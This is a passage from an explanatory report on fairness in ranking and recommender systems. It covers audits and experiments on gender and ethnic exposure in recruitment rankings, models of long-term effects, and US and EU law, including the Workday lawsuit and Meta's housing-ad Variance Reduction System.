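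The team concludes that LinkedIn probably adjusts the ranking by sex, but less effectively at the top, because the gap shrinks further down. This is weak evidence, since when the target is a group's share of the complete list, the gap has to reach zero by the end, whatever the order. The team chose eight searches for having the fewest hidden candidates, and six of them returned under 200 people, so the first 100 places covered most of those lists. The dips and peaks in skew around places 25, 50 and 75, where LinkedIn's pages end, are better evidence that some process works page by page, though it isn't clear from them which one.

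LinkedIn may also have changed its method. The auditors cite a 2023 paper in which LinkedIn describes exploring remedies that do not use demographic data, as well as notices that tell recruiters when a group is under-represented in their results. The auditors never saw such a notice.

They could conclude much less about race. Even after they reduced race to two categories, non-Hispanic white and other, the software's labels agreed with human judgement only 72% of the time. Neither group was consistently under-represented.

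### Who stays on the list

Recruiters often repeat a search over several days, so the team also measured churn, the share of a group's members in the first k places who are no longer there on a later day. In the first 25 places, churn was 7 percentage points higher for women than for men, and in the first 50 it was 4 points higher. Churn did not differ significantly between women and men in the first 75 or 100 places, or between the racial groups.

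In the job-title searches, 81% of the women and 73% of the men in the first 25 places were no longer there four days later. The auditors could not tell whether people left because they had found jobs or because LinkedIn had reordered the list.

The auditors treat faster turnover as a disadvantage, since a woman who drops out of the results after a day has less time to attract a recruiter. It is less clearly a disadvantage for women as a group. If other women take the vacated places, more women share the same exposure, as happens when a site deliberately rotates its rankings.

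### Where company and audit can be compared

The two studies use the same measure and the same kind of target, and the audit's gap is too large for the uncertainty about logarithms to explain. Both sets of results also indicate that an unconstrained ranking is not a safe default, since two-thirds of ordinary searches in LinkedIn's own test missed a minimum.

Most other conditions also differ. LinkedIn measured searches that its customers made around the world in 2018, while the auditors chose their own searches and saw only one network in one region more than six years later. LinkedIn's customers used the full product, while the auditors used Recruiter Lite, which hides some candidates. If LinkedIn balances the full list, the visible part can still be unbalanced. The auditors limited this problem by excluding searches with many hidden candidates. LinkedIn also infers sex differently from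 the auditors, so a list balanced by its labels will look slightly unbalanced by theirs. If the labels disagreed for 5% of people, that would probably account for only a small part of the gap.

The audit therefore shows that recruiters using the cheaper product in New York did not get the representation described in LinkedIn's 2019 figures, but it does not show that those figures were wrong.

### Choosing from a balanced list

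Neither study recorded whom recruiters chose. *What You See Is What You Get?* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this choice with more than 4,900 online participants. Each person read eight invented profiles for one of 14 professions and picked four to recommend to a friend. The researchers assigned names and pronouns at random and shuffled the order, so a preference for one sex could not come from qualifications or position in the list.

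When half of the candidates were women, participants showed no significant gender preference in ten professions. For example, women got half of the recommendations for plumbers, though they make up 3.5% of plumbers in the US. Preferences were significant in four other professions, where women got 60% of the recommendations for obstetrician-gynaecologists, 58% for nannies, 47% for urologists and 45% for dermatologists. Female participants favoured female obstetrician-gynaecologists however many men were on the list.

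This is encouraging for representation constraints, because if the people choosing have no preference, a group's share of the choices will match its share of the list. But only 100 people judged each balanced list, so the experiment could easily miss a preference of three percentage points. In some professions, opposite preferences among men and women cancelled out, but a candidate whose application goes to a single recruiter could still be affected by that recruiter's preference.

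### LinkedIn's algorithm with TaskRabbit workers

Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, tested the effect of order. They took three lists of ten workers from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring help with odd jobs. Each list had seven men and three women, with most of the women in the lower half. The researchers replaced the names and showed the lists to 1,079 people online, who picked four workers, in order of preference, for each of three jobs. Some participants saw TaskRabbit's order, some a random order and some an order from DetGreedy with a target of 42% women. These are the percentages of choices that went to women:

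| Job | First choice, TaskRabbit's order | First choice, re-ranked | All four choices, TaskRabbit's order | All four choices, re-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving assistance | 10.3% | 27.7% | 23.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 28.7% | 29.9% | 32.4% |
| Shopping | 20.7% | 27.8% | 28.5% | 32.9% |

Re-ranking brought women close to 30% of first choices, which was their share of the candidates. It had a smaller effect on their share of the four candidates chosen, raising it by 2.5 to 5.2 percentage points. Much of the improvement came from dropping TaskRabbit's order, since women already got 22% to 25% of first choices and 27% to 31% of all choices when the order was random.

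The published re-ranking put women in places 2, 4 and 6. With the same scores and targets, LinkedIn's rule, as its engineers describe it, would have put them in places 3, 5 and 8. The experiment therefore ranked the women higher than LinkedIn's algorithm would have, and probably overstates the algorithm's effect.

The results for the three lists show how loosely exposure and selection are connected. The usual position weights give the increase in women's exposure, and the last two columns average the results for the three jobs:

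| Women on the list | Women's places in TaskRabbit's order | Increase in women's exposure | Share of all choices before | Share of all choices after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced than the men | 4, 7, 10 | 35% | 18.2% | 22.4% |
| As good as the men or better | 6, 8, 10 | 48% | 45.8% | 47.0% |
| Similar to the men | 8, 9, 10 | 57% | 17.7% | 24.4% |

On the second list, increasing the women's exposure by almost half made hardly any difference. Participants had already noticed the women's good records and were choosing them disproportionately often. All ten workers fitted on one page, so participants could easily compare them. A similar change could matter much more in a search with hundreds of results, where many candidates get no attention.

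Some participants also applied their own ideas of fairness. In a sample of 100 detailed written answers, about 12% said they had tried to choose equal numbers of men and women. A few had knowingly favoured one sex for one job and compensated in the next. Such people can partly offset a biased ranking, but they also reduce the effect of correcting it.

To see whether re-ranking helps men as much as women, Sühr and colleagues repeated the test with the sexes swapped, so that each list had three men. They found no significant difference in how well the algorithm worked for men and women. The men did best in moving assistance, the job in which women had done worst. A ranking cannot remove a preference for men in that job, and an operator that wanted equal results would have to give women even more exposure for it.

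### When more exposure only restores balance

Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2026), in *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, studied ethnicity with 142 participants in Europe. For ten jobs, each participant shortlisted one or three candidates from a list of 10 or 20. Half of the candidates had European names and half had names common in countries such as Nigeria, Pakistan and Turkey. Half of those with non-European names also had foreign employers and universities, and described their experience in less common words.

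The researchers compared three ways of ordering candidates. One sorted them by how well they fitted the job, as rated by other people who couldn't see names or organisations. In the other two, each successive candidate had an 80% chance of coming from the favoured group, which was Europeans in one order and non-Europeans in the other. These two orders gave the favoured groups similar advantages in exposure but did not have equal and opposite effects on shortlisting. Non-Europeans' chance of being shortlisted was 22% lower than Europeans' when the order favoured Europeans, and still 1% lower when it favoured non-Europeans. Sorting by fit left a gap of 12%.

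For jobs where participants relied heavily on the ranking, the gap was 41% when the order favoured Europeans and 2% when it favoured non-Europeans. For jobs where they relied on it less, the gaps were 4% and zero. The researchers grouped the jobs afterwards, by how near the top of the ranking participants' choices were, so other differences between the jobs may have contributed.

They explain the asymmetry by "attention discrimination", the idea that recruiters look closely only at people who seem promising enough at first glance. If a high rank and a familiar background both improve that first impression, a top-ranked European has both advantages, while a top-ranked non-European has only the high rank.

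A foreign name alone did not seem to matter. Candidates whose names were the only sign of a non-European background made 18% of shortlists, compared with 17% for Europeans. Those with foreign employers, foreign universities and unusual wording made only 12%. Although the researchers had designed the groups to be equally qualified, raters who could not see names or organisations had scored this last group 3.04 out of 5, compared with 3.26 for Europeans. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how well the profiles seemed to match the job, rather than prejudice against foreigners.

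Participants made 27% of their choices from the bottom half of the list when full profiles were visible without clicking, and 22% when they had to click for details. The share was 31% for jobs where candidates were similar and 18% where they differed widely. Telling participants that an AI had selected the candidates made no detectable difference.

### Interviews with 12 recruiters

The participants in all three experiments had little at stake, and most were not professional recruiters. Fabris and colleagues therefore also watched 12 people with recruiting experience choose candidates for three jobs while thinking aloud, then interviewed them. Their experience ranged from a handful of recruitment processes to more than 1,000.

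Most recruiters read the list from top to bottom. Some compared the other candidates with the first strong one they found. This gives whoever comes first an advantage, even if the recruiter reads every profile. Six considered the location and size of a candidate's previous employers important. Four preferred people who already lived near the job, and one of them described relocation as "usually risky and costly". Such preferences can put recent migrants at a disadvantage wherever they appear in the ranking.

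Most recruiters also misunderstood the ranking, assuming that it sorted people by years of experience or number of matching skills when it used an overall rating. Someone looking for an experienced candidate might therefore stop reading the list too early. Four recruiters said that neither rank nor demographic information would affect their choice, but five others stressed how strongly the top places influence recruiters who are short of time.

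The researchers interviewed twelve people, some of whom they found through their own professional networks, so this sample can't show how common these habits are. The interviews do suggest reasons equal exposure might not produce equal shortlists.

### Effects over time

Equal exposure can also fail to close a gap when today's results influence tomorrow's. In *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems*, Akpinar, DiCiccio and colleagues (2022) simulated a social network that suggests people to connect with. Common rules that equalise exposure or usefulness between groups looked fair in aggregate but did not equalise the size of people's networks. According to Behzad and colleagues' summary, such rules can even increase the minority's disadvantage.

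A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose members of one group have 100 connections on average and members of another have 50, and the site shows each member to 20 potential contacts a month. People are more likely to accept someone with whom they share acquaintances, so 20% accept members of the first group and 10% accept members of the second. After ten months, the averages are 140 and 70. The gap has grown from 50 connections to 70, although exposure was equal every month.

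Other models give more hopeful results. Behzad and colleagues cite Hu and Chen (2018), in whose model a temporary constraint on hiring leads to lasting fairness in a labour market, and Cao and colleagues (2024), who found that differences in visibility on social networks tend to shrink over time. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* concludes that no intervention helps in every system, because its effect depends on how users and providers respond. It suggests using a fast controller to order each list to meet an exposure target, and a slower process to choose that target based on its long-term effects.

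All of these findings come from models and depend largely on what those models assume about behaviour. An experiment on a live site would be more convincing, but it would take a long time and could harm the people whose networks or careers it affected.

### Is exposure the right goal?

Patro and colleagues argue that the field has confused exposure with the benefits it is meant to measure. A higher position does not always bring more attention, and more attention does not always bring sales or lasting satisfaction. *Beyond Exposure* (2026) makes a similar argument about money. It proposes that providers of equally relevant items should earn similar amounts, which equal exposure will not achieve if the same exposure is worth more to some providers than to others.

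The experiments support this criticism only in part. Women in places 8 to 10 of the TaskRabbit lists gained from moving up, and favouring non-Europeans removed nearly all of their disadvantage. Fabris and colleagues say explicitly that they do not consider fair ranking ineffective. A candidate whom nobody sees has no chance of an interview, and a platform can control the order of the list.

Replacing exposure targets with hiring targets would also create problems. Hiring often happens outside the platform, months later, and depends on interviews and salaries that a ranking cannot influence. If employers are prejudiced, a hiring target would also give the disadvantaged group extra exposure and other candidates less, as a rule based on clicks can. It is more practical to constrain exposure and measure the results.

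LinkedIn's experiment showed recruiters one ranking or the other at random, so comparing the share of messages that went to women in each half would have shown how much the re-ranking helped women. If their share of exposure rose from 25% to 30% and their share of messages from 20% to 24%, the re-ranking would have increased their share of messages by a fifth. But their share of messages would still be smaller than their share of exposure, so the operator should next examine what recruiters see on the page and how they choose.

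Fabris and colleagues recommend following candidates through the whole recruitment process. They also suggest showing full profiles by default, but delaying names and other details that reveal a candidate's background. Delaying these details could remove some of the cues that the interviewed recruiters relied on, although even CVs without names contain others.

A platform can measure results by group without permanently labelling each person. Only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have stated their race, so the company developed a method that estimates racial probabilities from names and locations, encrypts and combines them, and then discards the individual estimates. Outsiders would need more access to check the results. Behzad and colleagues ask LinkedIn for documentation of its current ranking methods and for test accounts that real recruiters cannot see. These accounts would let auditors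 compare paired profiles, as Zhang and Kuhn did on the Chinese job boards.

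## What the law requires and permits

LinkedIn adopted its re-ranking rule voluntarily, but the law can also force an operator to change a ranking. Discrimination law protects the people being ranked, and in the EU other statutes protect businesses and users. The law is less settled on whether the operator may use people's sex or race to make the correction.

### Ranked candidates in US law

In US employment law, lowering women's scores because they are women would be a clear case of disparate treatment. A disparate impact claim does not require intent, but under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 the plaintiff must show that a specific practice disproportionately harms a group defined by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The employer can defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business, but still loses if it refused an alternative that would meet its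 needs with less harm.

A plaintiff could propose re-ranking as that alternative, especially if it reduces relevance as little as it did for the six applicants. But the plaintiff first has to prove the harm, which is harder for a ranking than for a yes-or-no decision. A ranking has no pass mark, so the measured disparity depends on how far recruiters read. Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply, and the first 20 places go to 14 men and six women. If the recruiter stops there, she reads 28% of the men's applications and 12% of the women's, a ratio of 0.43, far below the regulators' threshold of 0.8. If she reads 80 places, with 42 men and 38 women, the ratio is 0.90, which is above the threshold.

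### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched test of these rules is a lawsuit that Derek Mobley, a job applicant, brought in 2023 against Workday, which sells recruitment software. Mobley alleges that its tools are more likely to reject applicants who are Black, disabled or over 40. Workday replied that it is not the employer. According to the law firm Maynard Nexsen, the court let the claims proceed on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of the employers who use its software.

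In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. According to Akin Gump's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim*, the court treated the use of Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen people as one unified policy. Workday argues that the age discrimination statute lets employees, but not applicants, sue over disparate impact. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have agreed, but that the California district court hearing the case rejected this reading in an earlier lawsuit in 2017.

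As Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, a magistrate judge decided in May 2026 that Workday could keep its bias tests confidential because its lawyers had selected the data to give legal advice. Workday also did not have to give the plaintiffs its customers' applicant data, which it does not legally control. In June, Judge Rita Lin allowed claims under California law because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. She also allowed a claim that the tools use signs such as medical leave as a proxy for disability.

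On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin not to certify the proposed nationwide classes and to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that two companies built the three disputed features using different data, and that each customer decides whether and how to use them.

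This argument has some force. In the pymetrics audit, results varied widely between positions even though one vendor supplied all the models, so an average across thousands of employers could hide good and bad results. But if every applicant had to sue alone, few could afford to gather the data needed to show a disparity. The rulings so far address who may sue and with what evidence, not whether Workday's tools discriminate.

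Private lawsuits matter more now because the federal government has largely stopped bringing disparate impact cases. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had supported Mobley earlier in the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, and that September the EEOC told its staff to close all such investigations. An Amazon driver challenged the closure of her case, but a court dismissed the suit because she lacked standing. As Maatman and colleagues point out, the order did not change the statutes, so people can still sue employers themselves.

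### Recruitment systems in the EU

EU law similarly distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral criterion puts a group at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot justify it objectively. These rules already apply to employers who use ranking software.

The EU's AI Act adds duties meant to prevent the harm. It classifies systems that filter applications, evaluate candidates or target job advertisements as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, examine training data for bias, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for recruitment systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters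 Into Force*, July 2026).

Even then, providers will choose the measure of fairness themselves. The Act will require them to look for bias and address it, but it will not require a minimum share of women in the top ten or any particular division of exposure.

### Businesses and speakers

A shop that ranks low usually has no discrimination claim, because being a rival business is not a protected trait. It has to rely mainly on competition law. In the Google Shopping case, the European Commission fined Google for abusing its dominance in search. The EU's Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal in September 2024, more than seven years after the fine.

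The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules for "gatekeepers", very large platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. Article 6(5) forbids gatekeepers from ranking their own products and services more favourably than similar ones from other companies. It also requires them to apply transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions to ranking.

Franck and Peitz (*Recommendation Power*, 2026) conclude that the EU's Digital Markets Act constrains the design of recommender systems but does not regulate the power to recommend as such. They use independent advice to the user as their benchmark and identify 15 other objectives that may lead a platform to depart from it, such as selling prominence or keeping users on the site. The Act's ban on self-preferencing covers only the platform's own offers. If a booking site that owns no hotels ranks hotels paying 20% commission above better ones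 paying 10%, a lower-ranked hotel would need some other rule to challenge the ranking.

In *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power* (2026), Franck and Peitz argue that self-preferencing is neither necessary nor sufficient to identify how a ranking harms competition. For example, a booking site could protect itself from rivals by demoting hotels that charge less elsewhere, without favouring its own offerings.

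They also show that an honest platform has to decide what a good match is. Suppose Hotel A is worth €120 to a guest and costs €100, while Hotel B is worth €110 and costs €80. Ranking by worth puts A first, but ranking by worth minus price puts B first, at €30 against €20, and gives hotels a reason to charge less. An audit that holds prices fixed would miss any resulting price cuts, and Franck and Peitz warn that including such responses can reverse the conclusion about whether a ranking rule helps or harms.

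The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers publishers and other speakers as well as sellers. Most online platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of their recommender systems that does not use profiling. Every year they must assess systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. They must also take reasonable steps to reduce those risks, which can include changing the recommender. The DSA does not entitle any publisher to a share of exposure.

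A US law requiring platforms to rank speakers in a particular way would face a First Amendment obstacle. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that the amendment protects a platform's choices about which posts to show and in what order. The Court did not decide whether the amendment also protects rankings produced by algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour.

### Using sex or race to correct a ranking

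FA\*IR and LinkedIn's rule both place some candidates above others because of their group, and a man who loses a place as a result has reason to object under US law. Title VII protects men as well as women, and in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) the Supreme Court held that members of a majority need not meet a higher standard of proof. Since 1991, Title VII has also prohibited adjusting the scores of employment-related tests by race or sex. If a court treated a candidate's relevance score as such a test score, re-ranking could break this rule.

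*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) limits the defence that a correction was needed to avoid disparate impact. New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black and Hispanic ones. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

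The argument that a correction is lawful relies on two Supreme Court decisions. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Court accepted voluntary plans that gave some preference to Black workers and to women. The plans addressed clear imbalances in jobs that had long excluded these groups, and did not unnecessarily harm other workers. An operator could argue that a re-ranker harms men less than those plans harmed the workers they passed over, because it changes who is seen first, not who gets the job. The argument is stronger if the operator has evidence that the scores underrate women. LinkedIn's published rule is harder to defend this way, since it applies to every search whether or not anyone has found a bias.

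None of these cases involved a ranking algorithm, so the outcome of a challenge to one is uncertain. In *Ricci*, the Court said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. By analogy, using group data to test a model, remove a proxy or retrain the model before anyone applies should carry less legal risk than using it to re-rank known applicants, although re-ranking is usually easier to implement.

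EU law expressly allows positive action, but the Court of Justice has limited it. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court rejected automatic priority for women over equally qualified men. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted such priority when the employer also considered each man's individual circumstances. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a preference for women with lower qualifications. These rulings are a problem for any constraint that automatically moves lower-scoring women up a ranking, unless the operator can show that the scores mismeasure qualifications.

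In *Badeck* (2000), which is more helpful to an operator, the court accepted a German state's rule guaranteeing interviews to qualified women in fields where women were under-represented, because an interview offers an opportunity, not a job. A high place in a ranking arguably offers a similar opportunity.

To balance a ranking across groups, an operator needs to know who belongs to each group. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits processing data that reveals ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation, unless the person gives explicit consent or another exception applies. Guessing ethnicity from names is unlikely to avoid this prohibition. Sex and age are ordinary personal data, so balancing a ranking by either is legally easier than balancing it by ethnicity.

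The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, contains an exception that lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and when other data, such as synthetic data, would not be enough. Providers must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In the United States, limits on collecting such data depend on the sector. Lenders, for instance, generally may not ask applicants about race or sex, with exceptions such as for home mortgages.

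### Meta's housing advertisements

In 2022, a US court approved a settlement that imposed an exposure constraint on Meta, in which the protected groups are the users who see ads rather than the providers. The Justice Department had accused Meta of breaking the Fair Housing Act, partly by using algorithms that relied on protected characteristics to choose who saw housing ads. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid the maximum civil penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS). Under the *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing and the court made no finding of liability, so the case does not establish that the law requires such a constraint.

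The system starts from the users who fit an advertiser's targeting and calculates each group's share of all the ads they saw in the past 30 days. This share becomes the target. If women are half of those users but saw 60% of the ads, their target is 60%. The system then compares the target with the group's share of views of the housing ad:

variance = ½ × sum over groups of |target share − actual share|

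If the targets are 50% of views for men and 50% for women, but the actual shares are 40% and 60%, the variance is (0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 10%. To meet the targets, a tenth of all views would have to move from women to men.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe how the system changes who sees an ad. Whenever Meta can show someone an ad, it runs an auction and scores each competing ad:

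total value = bid × chance that the user acts + quality score

The VRS multiplies an ad's bid to make the ad more or less likely to win. In an invented example, an ad with a bid of 10, a 2% chance of a click and a quality score of 0.05 has a value of 10 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.25 and loses to a rival at 0.27. Multiplying its bid by 1.2 raises its value to 0.29, so it wins.

Users report their own sex, and Meta estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes. The software that adjusts the bids receives only group totals for these traits and an embedding that summarises each viewer. This probably makes the system easier to defend against a claim of disparate treatment than a re-ranker that uses each person's sex. But an embedding can reveal a person's sex or race without naming it, as the tests on CVs showed, and the adjustment is meant to change how many people from each group see the ad.

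The settlement did not require every ad to meet its targets. Meta and the Justice Department agreed on the percentage of housing ads that had to stay within a variance of 10% and of 5%, and raised these requirements in stages. The consultancy Guidehouse checked the results, which it published in *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) and a later report of the same title (2024). For ads with more than 1,000 views, they were:

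| Trait and limit on variance | Required, January–April 2023 | Achieved | Required, May–August 2024 | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta adds random noise to the race data to protect privacy. In tests on synthetic data by Guidehouse, the reviewer, this noise raised the average variance from 5.0% to 6.7%, so the real gaps may be smaller than the reported ones. However, Meta proposed and paid Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent, and Guidehouse had only the totals that Meta supplied.

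Imana and colleagues therefore tested the system from outside. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads for products such as insurance and golf, labelling one ad in each pair as housing to switch the VRS on. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance by race was above 10% without the VRS and below 10% with it. The researchers did not know Meta's targets, so they estimated them from the average of the ads with the VRS on, which makes those ads look closer to target. The results are therefore weaker evidence that the system met the exact limits than that it made delivery more consistent.

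On average, the VRS also reduced the number of people an ad reached by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12.0%. In four of six comparisons using an ad for a hair product, both groups saw the ad less when the VRS was on.

The settlement's terms have two further weaknesses. They count views rather than people, so showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equal. They also give every ad the same weight. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19% had 79% of the views, so a company could exempt those ads and still meet a requirement that covers 81% of ads. Imana and colleagues do not show that Meta exploited either weakness.

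An alternative to Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) is to divide the budget equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and run a separate campaign for each group. For the same money, this usually reached more people in every group than the VRS did. But it selects audiences by race and sex, which makes it more exposed to a claim of disparate treatment. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, recommends asking users which ads for economic opportunities they want to see, which would not require data on race or sex.

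*An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) reports that Meta voluntarily extended the VRS to US job and credit ads in October 2023. The VRS seems to have had much less effect on these ads than on housing ads. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair product ad as housing, 43% to 44% of its views came from Black users. With a job or credit label, the share was 55% to 60%, close to the 60% to 65% without the VRS. They tested only this one ad, three times with each label, but the gap suggests that Meta applied looser limits where no court required any.

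The settlement's four-year term ended on 27 June 2026. The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta, but the settlement no longer requires it to run the VRS or publish results. Outsiders can still test the system by buying pairs of ads.
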